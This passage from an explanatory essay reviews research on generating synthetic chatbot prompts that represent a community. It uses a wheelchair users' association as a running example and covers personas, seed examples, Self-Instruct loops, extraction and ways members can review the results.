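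The test couldn't detect a deeper problem with the method, which changed the personas' nationality and language but kept their life histories and social circumstances. The Bangladeshi patient therefore had a life written for an English-speaking one. Even if every judge had scored 100%, that would show only that the severity of the depression was preserved, not that anyone in Bangladesh lives like that. No clinician or native speaker read the conversations. Changing "wheelchair user in Boston" to "wheelchair user in Dhaka" would have the same weakness, because details such as a dispute with an American insurer would remain.

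### Who decides how the personas differ?

When a model writes the personas, its assumptions shape them before it writes any prompts. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and had them imagine the person behind each set. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white and 26% women, while GPT-3.5 made 89% white and 91% women. Both worked from the same answers, so the difference must come from the models.

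The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the highest score for *psychoticism*, a scale that covers traits such as coldness and nonconformity. The share of people whom GPT-4o described as LGBTQ+ rose from 30% to 94%, while GPT-3.5's share stayed below 1%. The association's developer would have no reason to ask for psychoticism, but a request for "angry" or "difficult" users could similarly lead a model to add an identity that the request didn't mention.

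*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites research in which model-written personas seemed informative and consistent but often relied on stereotypes and lacked the nuance of human-written ones.

Paglieri and colleagues have made the most elaborate attempt to vary a model's personas. The developer starts with a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A model expands it and proposes two or three *axes of difference*, such as budget and dietary preferences, along with survey questions for each. A program called a Persona Generator first outlines each person briefly, one after another, and decides where everyone falls on the axes. It then expands all the outlines into full personas at the same time. Deciding everyone's position first lets the program spread people out along the axes, which it couldn't do if it wrote each persona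 separately.

The researchers started with three simple versions of this program and used a system called AlphaEvolve to have Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the code. Each new version produced 25 personas for each of several questionnaires, and another model answered the questions as each persona. AlphaEvolve kept the versions whose answers were the most spread out on six measures, and continued for 500 rounds. The search took about three days, but the finished program takes little compute to run and also worked well with other models.

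The researchers tested the best version on ten new questionnaires and compared its personas with those from four other sources. The two strongest other sources were Nemotron Personas, a collection that follows US census-style statistics, and an instruction written by Claude Opus 4.6 that asks for diversity. In the table, "coverage" is the share of possible axis positions that the personas reach. The last column comes from a separate check against 1,000 real people's answers to a personality test.

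| Source of personas | Coverage on new questionnaires | Coverage of real people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Census-based collection | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Instruction asking for diversity | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The evolved program was clearly best. The order of the other two in the table is less certain, since the instruction did better than the census-based collection when compared with real people and on the questionnaires used for training. The evolved program's personas also varied more in behaviour. After an imagined car crash, some of them lost their temper, while the other methods' personas stayed polite to the driver who had hit them.

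However, the 0.82 score measures how well the personas covered axes that a model chose, using questions that a model wrote, rather than how well they covered what matters to people. Asked about wheelchair users, a model might propose independence, optimism and attitude to technology. The 25 personas could then include every combination of the three without including anyone who is waiting for a wheelchair repair. The check against real people is better evidence, but it covers general personality traits and still leaves out 37% of the range.

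The association can fix this fairly easily, because the program takes the axes as an input. Members could supply their own, such as who pays for repairs, how long a person has used a chair, and whether there is someone at home to help. The published results don't show how well the program would then work, because it evolved to spread out answers on a five-point scale, and answers like "my insurer pays" don't fit on one. *DeepPersona* offers another source of axes, a list of hundreds of human attributes built from thousands of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. These at least come from what users wrote, although a small community may hardly appear in those conversations.

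### Copying the mix of a real group

A developer who has real conversations can copy the mix of users from them. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called GroupPersona. The system labels each conversation in a reference collection on 12 aspects of the user's behaviour, such as politeness, brevity and persistence after a mistake. When grouping conversations, it drops labels that follow from others. For example, it drops "brief" for people who give commands and want a task done, because they usually write briefly. It forms between 73 and 104 groups of similar users, and the generator plays each group as often as it occurs in the collection.

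Across four collections, GroupPersona lowered the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from real behaviour to 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best of seven other persona methods. Two samples from the same reference collection differed by 0.026, so GroupPersona closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the best other method and that baseline. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the other methods received no statistics about the reference collection. Two of the four collections also contained conversations that a model had rewritten, so the reference behaviour was not entirely real.

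When the researchers removed only the information about how long messages and conversations should be, the divergence rose to 0.243 and the whole advantage disappeared. GroupPersona learned from 1,000 conversations per collection, while the association has 60 prompts. But those are enough to see how long members' messages tend to be, and the developer can tell the generator to follow those lengths, which could save the association some work.

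GroupPersona has the opposite weakness to the Persona Generator, because it can only reproduce the people in its reference collection and so keeps that collection's biases. Each generated conversation continues from the opening of a real one, so the system copies how people talk rather than what they need.

### Circumstances and labels

One persona for the association might be "Maria, 34, a determined wheelchair user from Ohio who loves adaptive sports". Her age, state and character give the generator nothing to ask about, so it will probably fall back on the wheelchair and produce a question about accessible gyms. Another persona might be "works early shifts at a warehouse, rents a flat with a narrow bathroom door, chair in for repair since March". This one already includes several problems to ask about, and a generator could hardly write ten prompts from it without mentioning a late repair,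 a loaner chair or a landlord.

A persona adds situations to the prompts when it includes circumstances that change what the person needs from a chatbot. These needn't involve disability. The easiest way to fill the gaps in the association's set is probably to give personas ordinary circumstances, such as a sister's wedding, a phone contract or a job with a lot of spreadsheets, because models readily include such things when writing prompts for other people.

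Combining circumstances at random doesn't work well. *The Chameleon's Limit* drew 2,000 combinations of attributes and had to discard 856 as incomplete or inconsistent. *MatrAIx* uses rules about which attributes can go together, and the association would need some too, for example to prevent a manual wheelchair from having a flat battery. Rules can remove impossible combinations, but they can't supply a circumstance the developer has never heard of. A detail like the repair depot lending chairs only on Tuesdays has to come from someone who knows about it, for example through sample prompts that members write or community health specialists check.

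None of these studies generates prompts for a community with and without personas and compares both sets with the community's own chatbot prompts. The association could do so on a small scale. Its developer would generate three sets of 240 prompts: one from personas built on circumstances, one from personas like Maria, and one with no persona but an equally long instruction. The developer would then calculate each set's coverage of members' 60 prompts. If the set from personas like Maria still covers about 40% and the set built on circumstances covers much more, the circumstances account for the difference. If all three cover about the same share, the personas have changed who seems to be asking without improving coverage.

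## What do examples written by community members add?

A member who has had trouble with the repair depot's opening hours can write a prompt about it: "depot only lends chairs on tuesdays, i work tuesdays, what are my options". If a developer gives the generator this prompt to expand from, it is called a *seed example*. Each seed adds at least one real situation to the set. It is less certain that 2,400 prompts expanded from 60 seeds can cover more of members' lives than the seeds themselves.

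Developers can show the generator a few examples written by community members, repeatedly add the generator's own output to those examples, split the members' examples into parts and recombine them, or train the generator on members' text.

### A few examples in the instructions

The simplest method is to paste six members' prompts into the instructions and ask the model for ten more. If one example is a terse complaint about a repair shop, the model is more likely to write other terse complaints. Examples also convey habits that are hard to describe, such as typing in lower case or leaving out the make of the chair.

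If the developer pastes in the same six prompts every time, the other 54 go to waste, so it is better to draw six at random for each call. Fifteen of the association's 60 prompts are about repairs, which means the chance that a call includes at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{45}{6}\Big/\binom{60}{6} \approx 84\%.$$

None of the 240 prompts the generator wrote without seeds were about repairs. Even hobbies, with only three prompts, would appear among the examples in about 28% of calls.

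The same mechanism causes *anchoring*, the tendency of outputs to stay close to the seeds. Given "chair STILL at shop. what now", a generator might write "scooter STILL at shop. what now" and "chair STILL at airport. what now". The airport prompt at least describes a new situation, but the scooter prompt adds almost nothing.

### The Self-Instruct loop

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, turned this method into a loop that could run for tens of thousands of prompts:

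1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks.
2. For each call, software drew eight tasks from the pool as examples, six written by people and two generated earlier.
3. GPT-3 wrote new tasks.
4. Software added a new task to the pool only if its similarity to every task already there was below 0.7.

The loop produced 52,445 tasks. Its similarity score, *ROUGE-L*, looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. In its usual form, if that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is

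$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

This filter would reject some of the association's prompts that describe different problems and keep some that describe the same one. "My landlord refused my ramp, how do I appeal?" and "My insurer refused my cushion, how do I appeal?" share seven of their nine words and score 0.78, so the filter would reject one of them. "The shop has had my chair for three weeks" and "chair STILL at shop. what now" score only 0.13, so the filter would keep both.

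The loop did work for its original purpose, teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions. Training on the generated tasks raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with private user data and human labels. In a separate test with human raters, models trained on thousands of generated tasks also did better than one trained on the 175 seeds alone, though the gains nearly stopped after about 16,000 tasks.

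It is less clear that the loop would add the right situations for a community. In a check of 200 generated tasks, 92% were valid, but a valid task isn't necessarily one that anybody would ask for. Wang and colleagues also warn that the gains may be concentrated on tasks common in the model's training text. A loop that started with an example about the depot's loaner chairs could easily go back to generating tasks about ramps.

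*REFINE-AF* (2025) later started from the same 175 tasks, and *SeRL* (2025) kept the 0.7 threshold. Whatever one university lab didn't think of in 2022 may therefore still be missing from data that other people generate.

### Taking prompts apart

A developer can also split members' prompts into parts and recombine them. "The loaner is 3 cm too wide for my bathroom door" contains a problem (the loaner doesn't fit) and a circumstance (a narrow door). Suppose the 60 prompts yield 25 problems, 12 circumstances and 8 deadlines. Combining one of each gives 2,400 possible prompts, the number the association needs. Some of the new combinations would be valuable, since a late repair has different consequences for someone who lives alone and starts a job on Monday. But all 2,400 prompts would still be about the same 25 problems.

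*SocialSim* (2025) used extraction to generate conversations about emotional support. GPT-4 turned real scenarios from a Chinese mental health question-and-answer collection into 3,229 personas of people seeking help. Liu and colleagues' GroupPersona system also relies on extraction.

The *SocialSim* researchers reviewed and corrected every persona by hand. An older experiment in *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) shows why this can be necessary. It used survey answers in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish people had described stereotypes about themselves. Human annotators had reduced each answer to short phrases, such as "are greedy", for use in bias tests. Felkner and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to do the same and told it how many phrases to find, which made the task easier than usual.

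GPT-3.5's phrases exactly matched the human ones in 5.4% of cases for the LGBTQ+ survey and 18.1% for the Jewish survey. Exact matching rejects phrases that have the same meaning but different wording. When the researchers read the LGBTQ+ phrases, they judged 38% correct and another 22% correct in meaning but ungrammatical.

The remaining errors were more serious than bad wording. In the LGBTQ+ survey, 31% of the phrases expressed something the respondent hadn't written, and 6% reversed the meaning. Nearly 30% of the phrases from lesbian respondents, many of whom had described being catcalled, were reversed, which produced test sentences such as "Lesbians catcall others." Other phrases were incomplete, such as "control" for the stereotype that Jews control the US government.

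The invented phrases were also repetitive. GPT-3.5 repeatedly produced "are promiscuous" and "are confused" for LGBTQ+ people, and "are greedy" and "are manipulative" for Jewish people. It seems to have used the best-known stereotypes whenever it couldn't find a phrase in the answer. As a result, the tests built from its phrases were poor substitutes for the human ones. Across 20 models, bias scores on the human version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the generated version for LGBTQ+ people, and 73% for Jewish people.

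GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models probably make far fewer of these mistakes. The association should still watch for them, because extraction can remove the detail that made a seed useful. For example, "has difficulty accessing repair services" is an accurate summary for the member who works on Tuesdays, but a generator given only that summary is unlikely to write about Tuesdays. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model copy the member's own words into each piece and letting members check the result.

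### Training on members' text

Sixty prompts are too few to retrain a generator, but members may have written much more on a forum. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) describes a way to use text that wasn't written as prompts. The method uses a small set of instructions with human-written answers to train a model to write the instruction when given the answer. The model then reads passages from the web and writes an instruction that each passage would answer.

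The association could give such a model a forum reply explaining how to complain about a late repair, and get back a question that someone might have asked. The subject would come from what a member chose to explain rather than from the generator's tendencies. Questions that nobody on the forum could answer would still be missing. In the 2023 study, some of the generated instructions were poor, so the researchers had to select the good ones before training on them.

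In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) sorted posts from five political and three diet communities on Reddit by topic. They gave GPT-4o batches of 50 posts on the same topic and had it write questions along with each community's likely answer. They then fine-tuned a separate model for each community. Generating the data cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet.

Two of their choices would reduce coverage for the association. They kept a topic only if all the communities in its field, or all but one, discussed it, and they capped the number of batches per topic. These choices suited their aim of comparing communities' opinions. But the first would remove any topic that only wheelchair users discuss, such as casters, and the second would hide how often members raise the remaining topics.

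Training a model on members' text also doesn't guarantee that it will write about the right topics. When Borah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people's questions, its style improved more reliably than its choice of topics.

### How closely outputs follow the seeds

Hussain, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Grounded Exemplars Improve Synthetic Conversations for Health-Related Social Needs Navigation*, measured one effect of anchoring. They used GPT-4o to generate conversations with a chatbot that helps American families find food assistance. People role-playing users with assigned profiles had written 50 seed conversations. Some versions of the instructions to GPT-4o included whole seed conversations, and others included single exchanges taken from them.

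Showing GPT-4o single exchanges instead of whole conversations raised the Vendi score for wording by about 12% on average, apparently because whole conversations had given it a structure to copy. The range of topics did not widen, though. One of the study's two Vendi scores for meaning fell slightly in five of the six comparisons, and the other hardly changed.

The study's main idea was to replace abstract labels with phrases someone might say, which the researchers call *socially grounded exemplars*. "Benefit recipient" became "on SNAP" (the US food assistance programme), and "homeless" became "living in a shelter". GPT-4o wrote the phrases, and two annotators accepted 85% of a sample of 500. Four social workers specialising in community behavioural health then compared 130 conversations in pairs without knowing how each had been generated. All four versions below used single exchanges as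 seeds.

| Added to the user's profile | Preference score | Vendi score, wording | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 252 | 35.9 |
| Concrete phrases | 0.66 | 289 | 35.1 |
| Phrases and demographic labels | 0.35 | 296 | 33.3 |
| Phrases and a name | 0.75 | 284 | 33.2 |

On the usual scale for such scores, 0.66 means a specialist would prefer the version with phrases to the one without about 66% of the time. The version with names has a lead too small to be reliable. The version with demographic labels had the most varied wording but scored lower with the specialists than the version with phrases alone, which is another reason not to choose a method by its diversity score.

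These results show that concrete phrases help, but they don't show that community members have to write them. Many texts mention SNAP, so GPT-4o's training covered it, but that training probably didn't cover what wheelchair users in one town call their repair depot. Concrete details also have limits. In *Towards conversational assistants for health applications*, Tayal, Salunke and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to generate conversations for African-American patients with heart failure. Giving it details such as a patient's neighbourhood and income improved the conversations, but they still lacked empathy.

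### Moving away from the seeds

The usual counters to anchoring are to rotate the seeds, steer each batch towards thin areas, and filter new prompts against those already accepted.

Rotation can mean drawing different members' prompts for each call, as above, or replacing old seeds with generated ones. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) does the latter, using records from the training process to choose the replacements. This brings in new material, but it can gradually remove what members contributed. Suppose 60% of a generator's prompts follow the situations in its examples, and the other 40% follow its own tendencies and are never about repairs. If the examples are members' prompts and 25% of them are about repairs, 15% of the output will be about repairs. If the next batch takes all its examples from that output, the share falls to 9%, and repeating the process lowers it to 5.4%.

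If six of every eight examples still come from members, as in *Self-Instruct*, the share $x$ stops falling when

$$x = 0.6\,(0.75\times 25\% + 0.25\,x),$$

which gives about 13%. The association should therefore keep members' prompts among the examples in every batch.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined steering and filtering. Their benchmark tests whether models detect that a task is impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. Experts wrote the seeds, and a model expanded them in small batches. The instructions for each batch included a few seeds, a request for a tool or setting that was still under-represented, and a list of recently accepted items to avoid.

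Four filters then removed duplicates. The most useful one for a community reduces each item to a tool, an object and an action, regardless of wording, and rejects any combination already in the set. The association could use equipment, obstacle and goal instead. "Chair STILL at shop. what now" and the prompt about a three-week wait would both become "wheelchair, overdue repair, get it back", while the prompts about the landlord's ramp and the insurer's cushion would remain separate.

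The filter needs a looser limit when the prompts represent a community. Late repairs are common, but a limit of one prompt per combination would leave only one prompt about them among 2,400. A limit of ten or twenty would be more sensible. As with the axes for personas, members should supply the list of areas with too few prompts.

Asking for several prompts per call also helps when the model is given seed examples. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a study of software requirements, compared one output per call with twenty. Asking for twenty reduced repeated phrasing by 25 to 28% and average similarity between outputs by 22 to 28%.

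### Borrowing another group's seeds

A small group with no seeds of its own might consider using another group's. Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *ToxSyn-PT* to train software that detects hate speech in Portuguese. They started with 160 handwritten sentences, half about Black people and half about women, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. GPT-4o Mini used these as examples to write about nine groups, including Muslims, immigrants and disabled people. It followed 26 templates for different kinds of speech, such as playing down a group's problems.

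This stage produced 10,790 sentences. The model then paraphrased each one twice, sometimes swapping in a different group, which brought the total to 31,589 after filtering. A last round drew its examples from these generated sentences instead of the original 160. With some neutral sentences added, the final set had 53,274 sentences, including 5,428 about disabled people, none of which came from a handwritten example about disability.

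Three native speakers labelled about 5,200 of the sentences and changed around 6% of the labels for hatefulness and under 1% of those for the targeted group, so the sentences usually matched their intended labels. That doesn't show that people attack disabled Brazilians in these ways. Brito and colleagues see a similar problem in an English collection they translated, which includes the watermelon stereotype about Black people, because it makes little sense in Portuguese. Swapping one group for another in a sentence can also produce a stereotype that makes little sense.

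Detection was not clearly worse for groups with borrowed seeds than for groups with their own, but it wasn't good for the groups with their own seeds either. On real Portuguese comments, the trained software scored 0.63 for both groups with their own seeds, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the groups without their own seeds, it scored 0.64 for LGBTQIA+ people, 0.59 for immigrants and 0.54 for elderly people, although only 44 comments were about elderly people. These tests didn't include disabled people.

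Hate speech may also transfer between groups more easily than practical problems do, because insults aimed at different groups often share sentence structures. "My wheelchair has been at the repair shop for three weeks" sounds silly if the generator replaces the wheelchair with a white cane, and no such swap will produce a question about a screen reader that can't read a bank's website.

### Deriving the rules from the examples

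The association wrote its rules first and then needed prompts to test them. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with questions that African experts wrote and derives both the rules and the conversations from them. The benchmark tests *guardian models*, which check whether a chatbot's answers follow a set of rules.

The questions come from a project led by Google and Makerere University in Uganda, which Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amplify Initiative*. The project trained professionals such as nurses, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, and 155 of them wrote 8,091 queries in seven languages, about 52 per person. *UbuntuGuard* lists their countries as Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, while *Amplify Initiative* lists all of these except South Africa.

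The queries contain the kind of detail that a generator seldom produces unprompted. One describes older Basoga men in Uganda who brush their teeth with charcoal because they believe it prevents chronic disease. Another, from Ghana, describes a pupil who uses a wheelchair but has to climb the stairs to her classroom.

However, the number of queries on a subject is a poor guide to how often people face it, because the collection was designed to cover a range of situations rather than match their proportions. The organisers chose the topics in advance and asked for queries likely to draw a harmful answer, and an app warned writers whose queries resembled earlier ones.

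Abdullahi and colleagues used a subset of the English queries. For each one, the process was:

1. GPT-5 received the query with its country, subject and other labels, and wrote 5 to 8 rules for how a chatbot should respond.
2. Two other models wrote short conversations that opened with the query. In one version the chatbot followed every rule, and in the other it broke at least one.
3. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages, and an automatic quality score removed poor translations.

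In one example, someone asks whether to become a pastor, since people say Nigerian pastors are rich. GPT-5 wrote seven rules, including one against presenting the job as a way to get rich quickly and one about how churches differ on ordaining women. In the version that breaks the rules, the chatbot suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative.

The researchers tested 15 guardian and general-purpose models. The table gives four of their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses violations or flags good answers.

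| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-3.1 (8B) | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English tests overestimate how safe models are in other languages, and the table supports this. The lower scores came from the languages themselves, and perhaps partly from the machine translation, which native speakers checked for only 20 samples in each of four languages. The table doesn't show that local situations are hard for models, since the English column covers African situations too, and even a small general-purpose model scored 98 on it. Llama Guard scored low in English because it applies its own fixed rules and can't take new ones.

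This approach has a clear advantage for the association because every rule would start from a situation that someone had described. The depot prompt might lead to a rule that the chatbot should ask about working hours before it suggests an appointment, and such a rule is unlikely to come up in an evening of discussing principles. But the expert supplies only the question, and GPT-5 generates the rules for a good answer. Automatic checks confirmed the number and form of the rules, but the paper doesn't report that the experts reviewed their content. The association would have to vote on such rules, as it did on its first twelve.

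Generating conversations this way also doesn't widen the range of situations, because each conversation opens with an expert's own query. The paper doesn't compare these conversations with ones generated without the experts' queries, so it can't show how much the experts' contribution improved the set.

### A fair test of seeds

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. It used a model to rewrite real posts one by one to remove toxic content. The rewritten posts were slightly more varied than the originals and much more varied than conversations that a model had generated freely. The association could therefore probably rewrite members' prompts to hide who sent them without making them all sound alike. But each real post yielded only one rewritten post, so 60 prompts would yield 60. The comparison doesn't show how varied the prompts would be if each seed had to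 produce 40.

The association could test this itself. It can't score a seeded set against the seeds, because a generator that copied all 60 would get 100%. Some members' prompts have to stay hidden from the generator:

1. Divide the 60 prompts into five groups of 12, keeping prompts from the same member together.
2. Hide one group and give the generator the other 48 as seeds. Generate 240 prompts.
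3. Generate 240 more with the same instructions but no seeds, and another 240 with 48 seeds that a model wrote.
4. For each hidden prompt, have someone who doesn't know how each set was made decide whether the set contains the same situation.
5. Repeat with each of the other groups hidden.

Each of the 60 prompts then counts once towards coverage. The test includes model-written seeds because any examples might help, whoever wrote them. If the model-written seeds raise coverage as much as members' seeds do, the association can save its members the work of writing them. The developer should also check precision, since a generator could match more hidden prompts by guessing wildly.

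A generator can score high just by rewording its seeds. Nine of the 60 prompts were each the only one of their kind, so such a generator could cover up to 51 hidden prompts, or 85%. Those nine prompts test whether a generator can produce kinds of prompts that its seeds don't include. If it finds none of them, collecting more prompts from community members will widen the set more than generating more will.

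The association could run a harder version of the test, modeled on an experiment by He and colleagues in which the training and test questions had no topics in common. It would withhold all 12 paperwork prompts and check whether the generator still writes about paperwork when given the other 48. If it does, the seeds help the generator move beyond ramps to parts of members' lives that the seeds themselves don't cover. If it doesn't, the seeds add only their own topics, and the association needs some for every kind of situation.

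Repeating the test with 6, 12, 24 and 48 seeds would show how many are worth collecting. Sixty hidden prompts are enough to detect a rise in coverage from 40% to 70%, but would usually be too few to detect one from 40% to 50%. The developer must also not adjust the instructions after reading the hidden prompts. After the test, all 60 can serve as seeds for the final set, but the association will then need new prompts from members to test the chatbot.

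## Who should write the examples and check the results?

The association's 60 prompts came from whoever answered its request, so the seeds and the reference set have the same gaps. If no nursing home residents replied, a generated set could leave them out and still score 100% for coverage.

Felkner and colleagues had this problem with their survey about antisemitism. They advertised it through their own contacts, Jewish social media, synagogues and student organisations, and 203 people answered. The respondents were fairly evenly spread by age and religious denomination, but the great majority were white and American. Most were Ashkenazi, with family roots in central or eastern Europe, and very few were Sephardi, Mizrahi or Persian. The survey produced too few answers about particular subgroups for reliable results, but those it did produce suggest that bias varies between subgroups. Language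 models favoured the antisemitic version of a sentence 69% of the time on average, but 84% of the time when the sentence was about Jewish women.

Asking professionals instead of ordinary members narrows the examples in another way. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues are designing a test of language models for people who practise restorative and transformative justice, which tries to repair harm instead of punishing it. Nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience shaped the values for the test, and the researchers took their findings back to them to check. The prompts will represent tasks that practitioners want help with. Consulting practitioners is sensible because they will use the system. But five of the 12 values concern the practitioner's own conduct, such as whether an answer encourages practitioners to notice their own stress. A victim deciding whether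 to meet the person who hurt her would probably ask about other things.

The association could make the same mistake by asking occupational therapists to write its prompts. They know a lot about cushions and pressure sores, including dangerous cases that most members never encounter, but they rarely hear about a member's phone contract. Their prompts would be a useful addition to members' prompts but a poor substitute.

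### Reaching members who differ

Suppose 5% of members live in nursing homes. A random sample of 60 would include three of them on average, which is too few to show what they ask about. If a situation makes up a share $s$ of a subgroup's prompts, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}.$$

A random sample needs 14 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a situation that makes up 20% of the subgroup's prompts, and 29 for one that makes up 10%. The association could therefore collect 15 prompts from each of four subgroups and find most of their common problems, but not most of their rarer ones.

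This gives small subgroups too much space, so the developer has to reweight the situations. If $w_g$ is subgroup $g$'s share of all members' messages and $p_{i\mid g}$ is the share of its prompts about situation $i$, then

$$p_i = \sum_g w_g\, p_{i\mid g}.$$

If 6 of the 15 nursing home prompts are about staff who leave the wheelchair out of reach, that situation makes up 40% of the nursing home prompts and 10% of all 60 prompts. But if nursing home residents send 5% of members' messages, the situation's real share of messages is 40% of 5%, or 2%.

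The subgroups should reflect differences that change what people ask, such as the type of chair, who pays for repairs and whether anyone else is at home. Members can say which differences matter most. A newsletter alone is usually not enough to reach the subgroups. For *Lived experience in dialogue*, Guan, Jadnanansing and colleagues wanted to hear from young people with little money, so they recruited through community health organisations that already served them. Researchers under 25 led all the workshops and interviews. The association could similarly ask repair shops and nursing homes to pass on its request.

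### When members disagree about what is realistic

A member who owns her home may call a prompt about hidden wheelchairs far-fetched, while a nursing home resident recognises it immediately. A majority vote would usually remove the prompt. If 10% of members have faced a situation and three random members each judge it by their own experience, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two will recognise it and a 73% chance that none will.

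One community member's credible account should be enough to keep a scenario, even if many other members have never experienced it. Reviewers who doubt a prompt should have to say what makes it impossible. For example, they could delete a prompt about charging a manual wheelchair because manual wheelchairs have no battery. If they have simply never heard of the situation, that is a reason to show the prompt to someone from another subgroup.

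Members may also agree that something happens but disagree about how much it matters. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical project in which volunteers rate obstacles on pavements. Some consistently change the ratings for uneven surfaces, and a discussion reveals that they are thinking of different mobility devices. The researchers then propose a separate rating for each kind of device. The association could do the same when a prompt seems trivial to people with power chairs and urgent to people with manual ones, because an average of the two ratings would represent neither group's view.

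### Labelling prompts one at a time

Members can review generated prompts in several ways, and a developer who reports only that "humans checked the data" hasn't said which one they used. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues examined 52 papers and found that 32 used human evaluators. The papers had no common goals, measures or standards for who should take part. Even "human likeness" meant different things in different papers.

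The most common approach is to judge each item separately. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this carefully for a safety test in ten African languages. They had Grok 3, a model from xAI, invent about 500 scenarios per language, set in countries where people speak it. Three native speakers rated each scenario's plausibility and cultural authenticity on a five-point scale. Grok then wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for most scenarios, and three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe and chose a risk category.

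For nine languages, at least 98.8% of the scenarios' ratings were good, counting a middling 3 as good. For Wolof, the figure was about 85%. Some scenarios were too rare for the annotators to know, so the researchers looked for news articles and Facebook posts about similar events. This is better than letting the majority overrule the one person who recognises a scenario, but it wouldn't help with a problem that nobody has written about publicly.

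The labels on the prompts were also consistent. After teams with lower agreement had reviewed their labels, all three annotators agreed on whether a prompt was safe in 98.8% of cases on average. But the researchers don't report asking whether anyone would send such a prompt. In one example, the user wants a phishing email from the UN refugee agency's office in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with a named cryptocurrency wallet and tips for building a list of donors. The request is obviously harmful, but a real fraudster might just type "write email from unhcr asking for donations".

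The researchers recruited annotators through an African AI community and favoured people with backgrounds in linguistics and translation. These skills help with correcting translations, which was also part of the job, but someone can have them without having lived through the events in a scenario. For example, the paper lists Kenya as the Swahili team's country, but the Swahili scenarios also cover Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

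Even better annotators couldn't have reported a missing situation through these ratings. If Grok had written nothing about disputes over fishing permits in Senegal, the ratings would not have shown the omission. Three wheelchair users could approve all 240 of the association's generated prompts, and coverage would still be 40%.

### Asking what is missing

Reviewers have to look at the whole set to find a gap. Guan and colleagues had 24 young people create seven personas in workshops. They then showed the full set to 14 young people, parents and youth care workers, and asked what the personas left out and what other information a chatbot should have.

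Members can easily read seven personas in one sitting, but not 2,400 prompts. The association's developer could instead show them a list of situations, with the number of prompts about each and a few examples. Each reviewer should write down the last five problems they dealt with before seeing the list, because a long list of access problems could easily make them think of more of them.

Two reviewers who work separately can also give a rough idea of how many gaps remain. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ gaps, with $m$ on both lists, the estimated total is

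$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one reviewer names 10 missing situations and another names 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's list. If she also found about 40% of all the missing situations, there are about 20 in total. Together they named 14, so about 6 are still unnamed. This estimate will be too low if the reviewers lead similar lives and too high if their lives have little in common, so it is only a guide to whether another reviewer would be worthwhile.

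### Blind comparison with real prompts

A developer can also mix generated prompts with real ones and ask members which is which. In *Artificial Allies* (Godeme, Hill and colleagues, 2024), 22 people judged 100 sentences from mental health peer support, in which people with experience of mental illness help others. GPT-4 Turbo had written 69 of the sentences. Thirteen of the judges were professional peer supporters, and the other nine worked with AI.

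The peer supporters scored 36.4% for accuracy, compared with 48.6% for the AI workers. Of the sentences they judged to be human, 83.3% came from the model, compared with the roughly 69% expected from random guessing. It is uncertain whether accuracy was below chance, as the researchers say. The score they describe takes the judges' confidence into account, so 50% may not be the right benchmark, and another of their measures found a slight ability to tell the two sources apart.

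The peer supporters were also more likely to attribute a sentence to AI if it showed poor support, so they may have been judging quality instead of origin. Members of the association could similarly accept a polite, complete prompt as real and reject "chair STILL at shop. what now".

Godeme and colleagues conclude that synthetic text can imitate human communication in this setting, but their results support that only for single sentences. In *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) argue more generally that believable text isn't necessarily legitimate evidence about people.

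Comparing batches would work better. The developer could show members 20 real prompts and 20 generated ones and ask which batch came from wheelchair users. Since a quarter of members' prompts are about repairs, a real batch would include at least one repair prompt 99.7% of the time, while a batch from the association's original generator would never include any. Members might notice this immediately, even if they couldn't identify any of the generated prompts individually.

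### The appearance of participation

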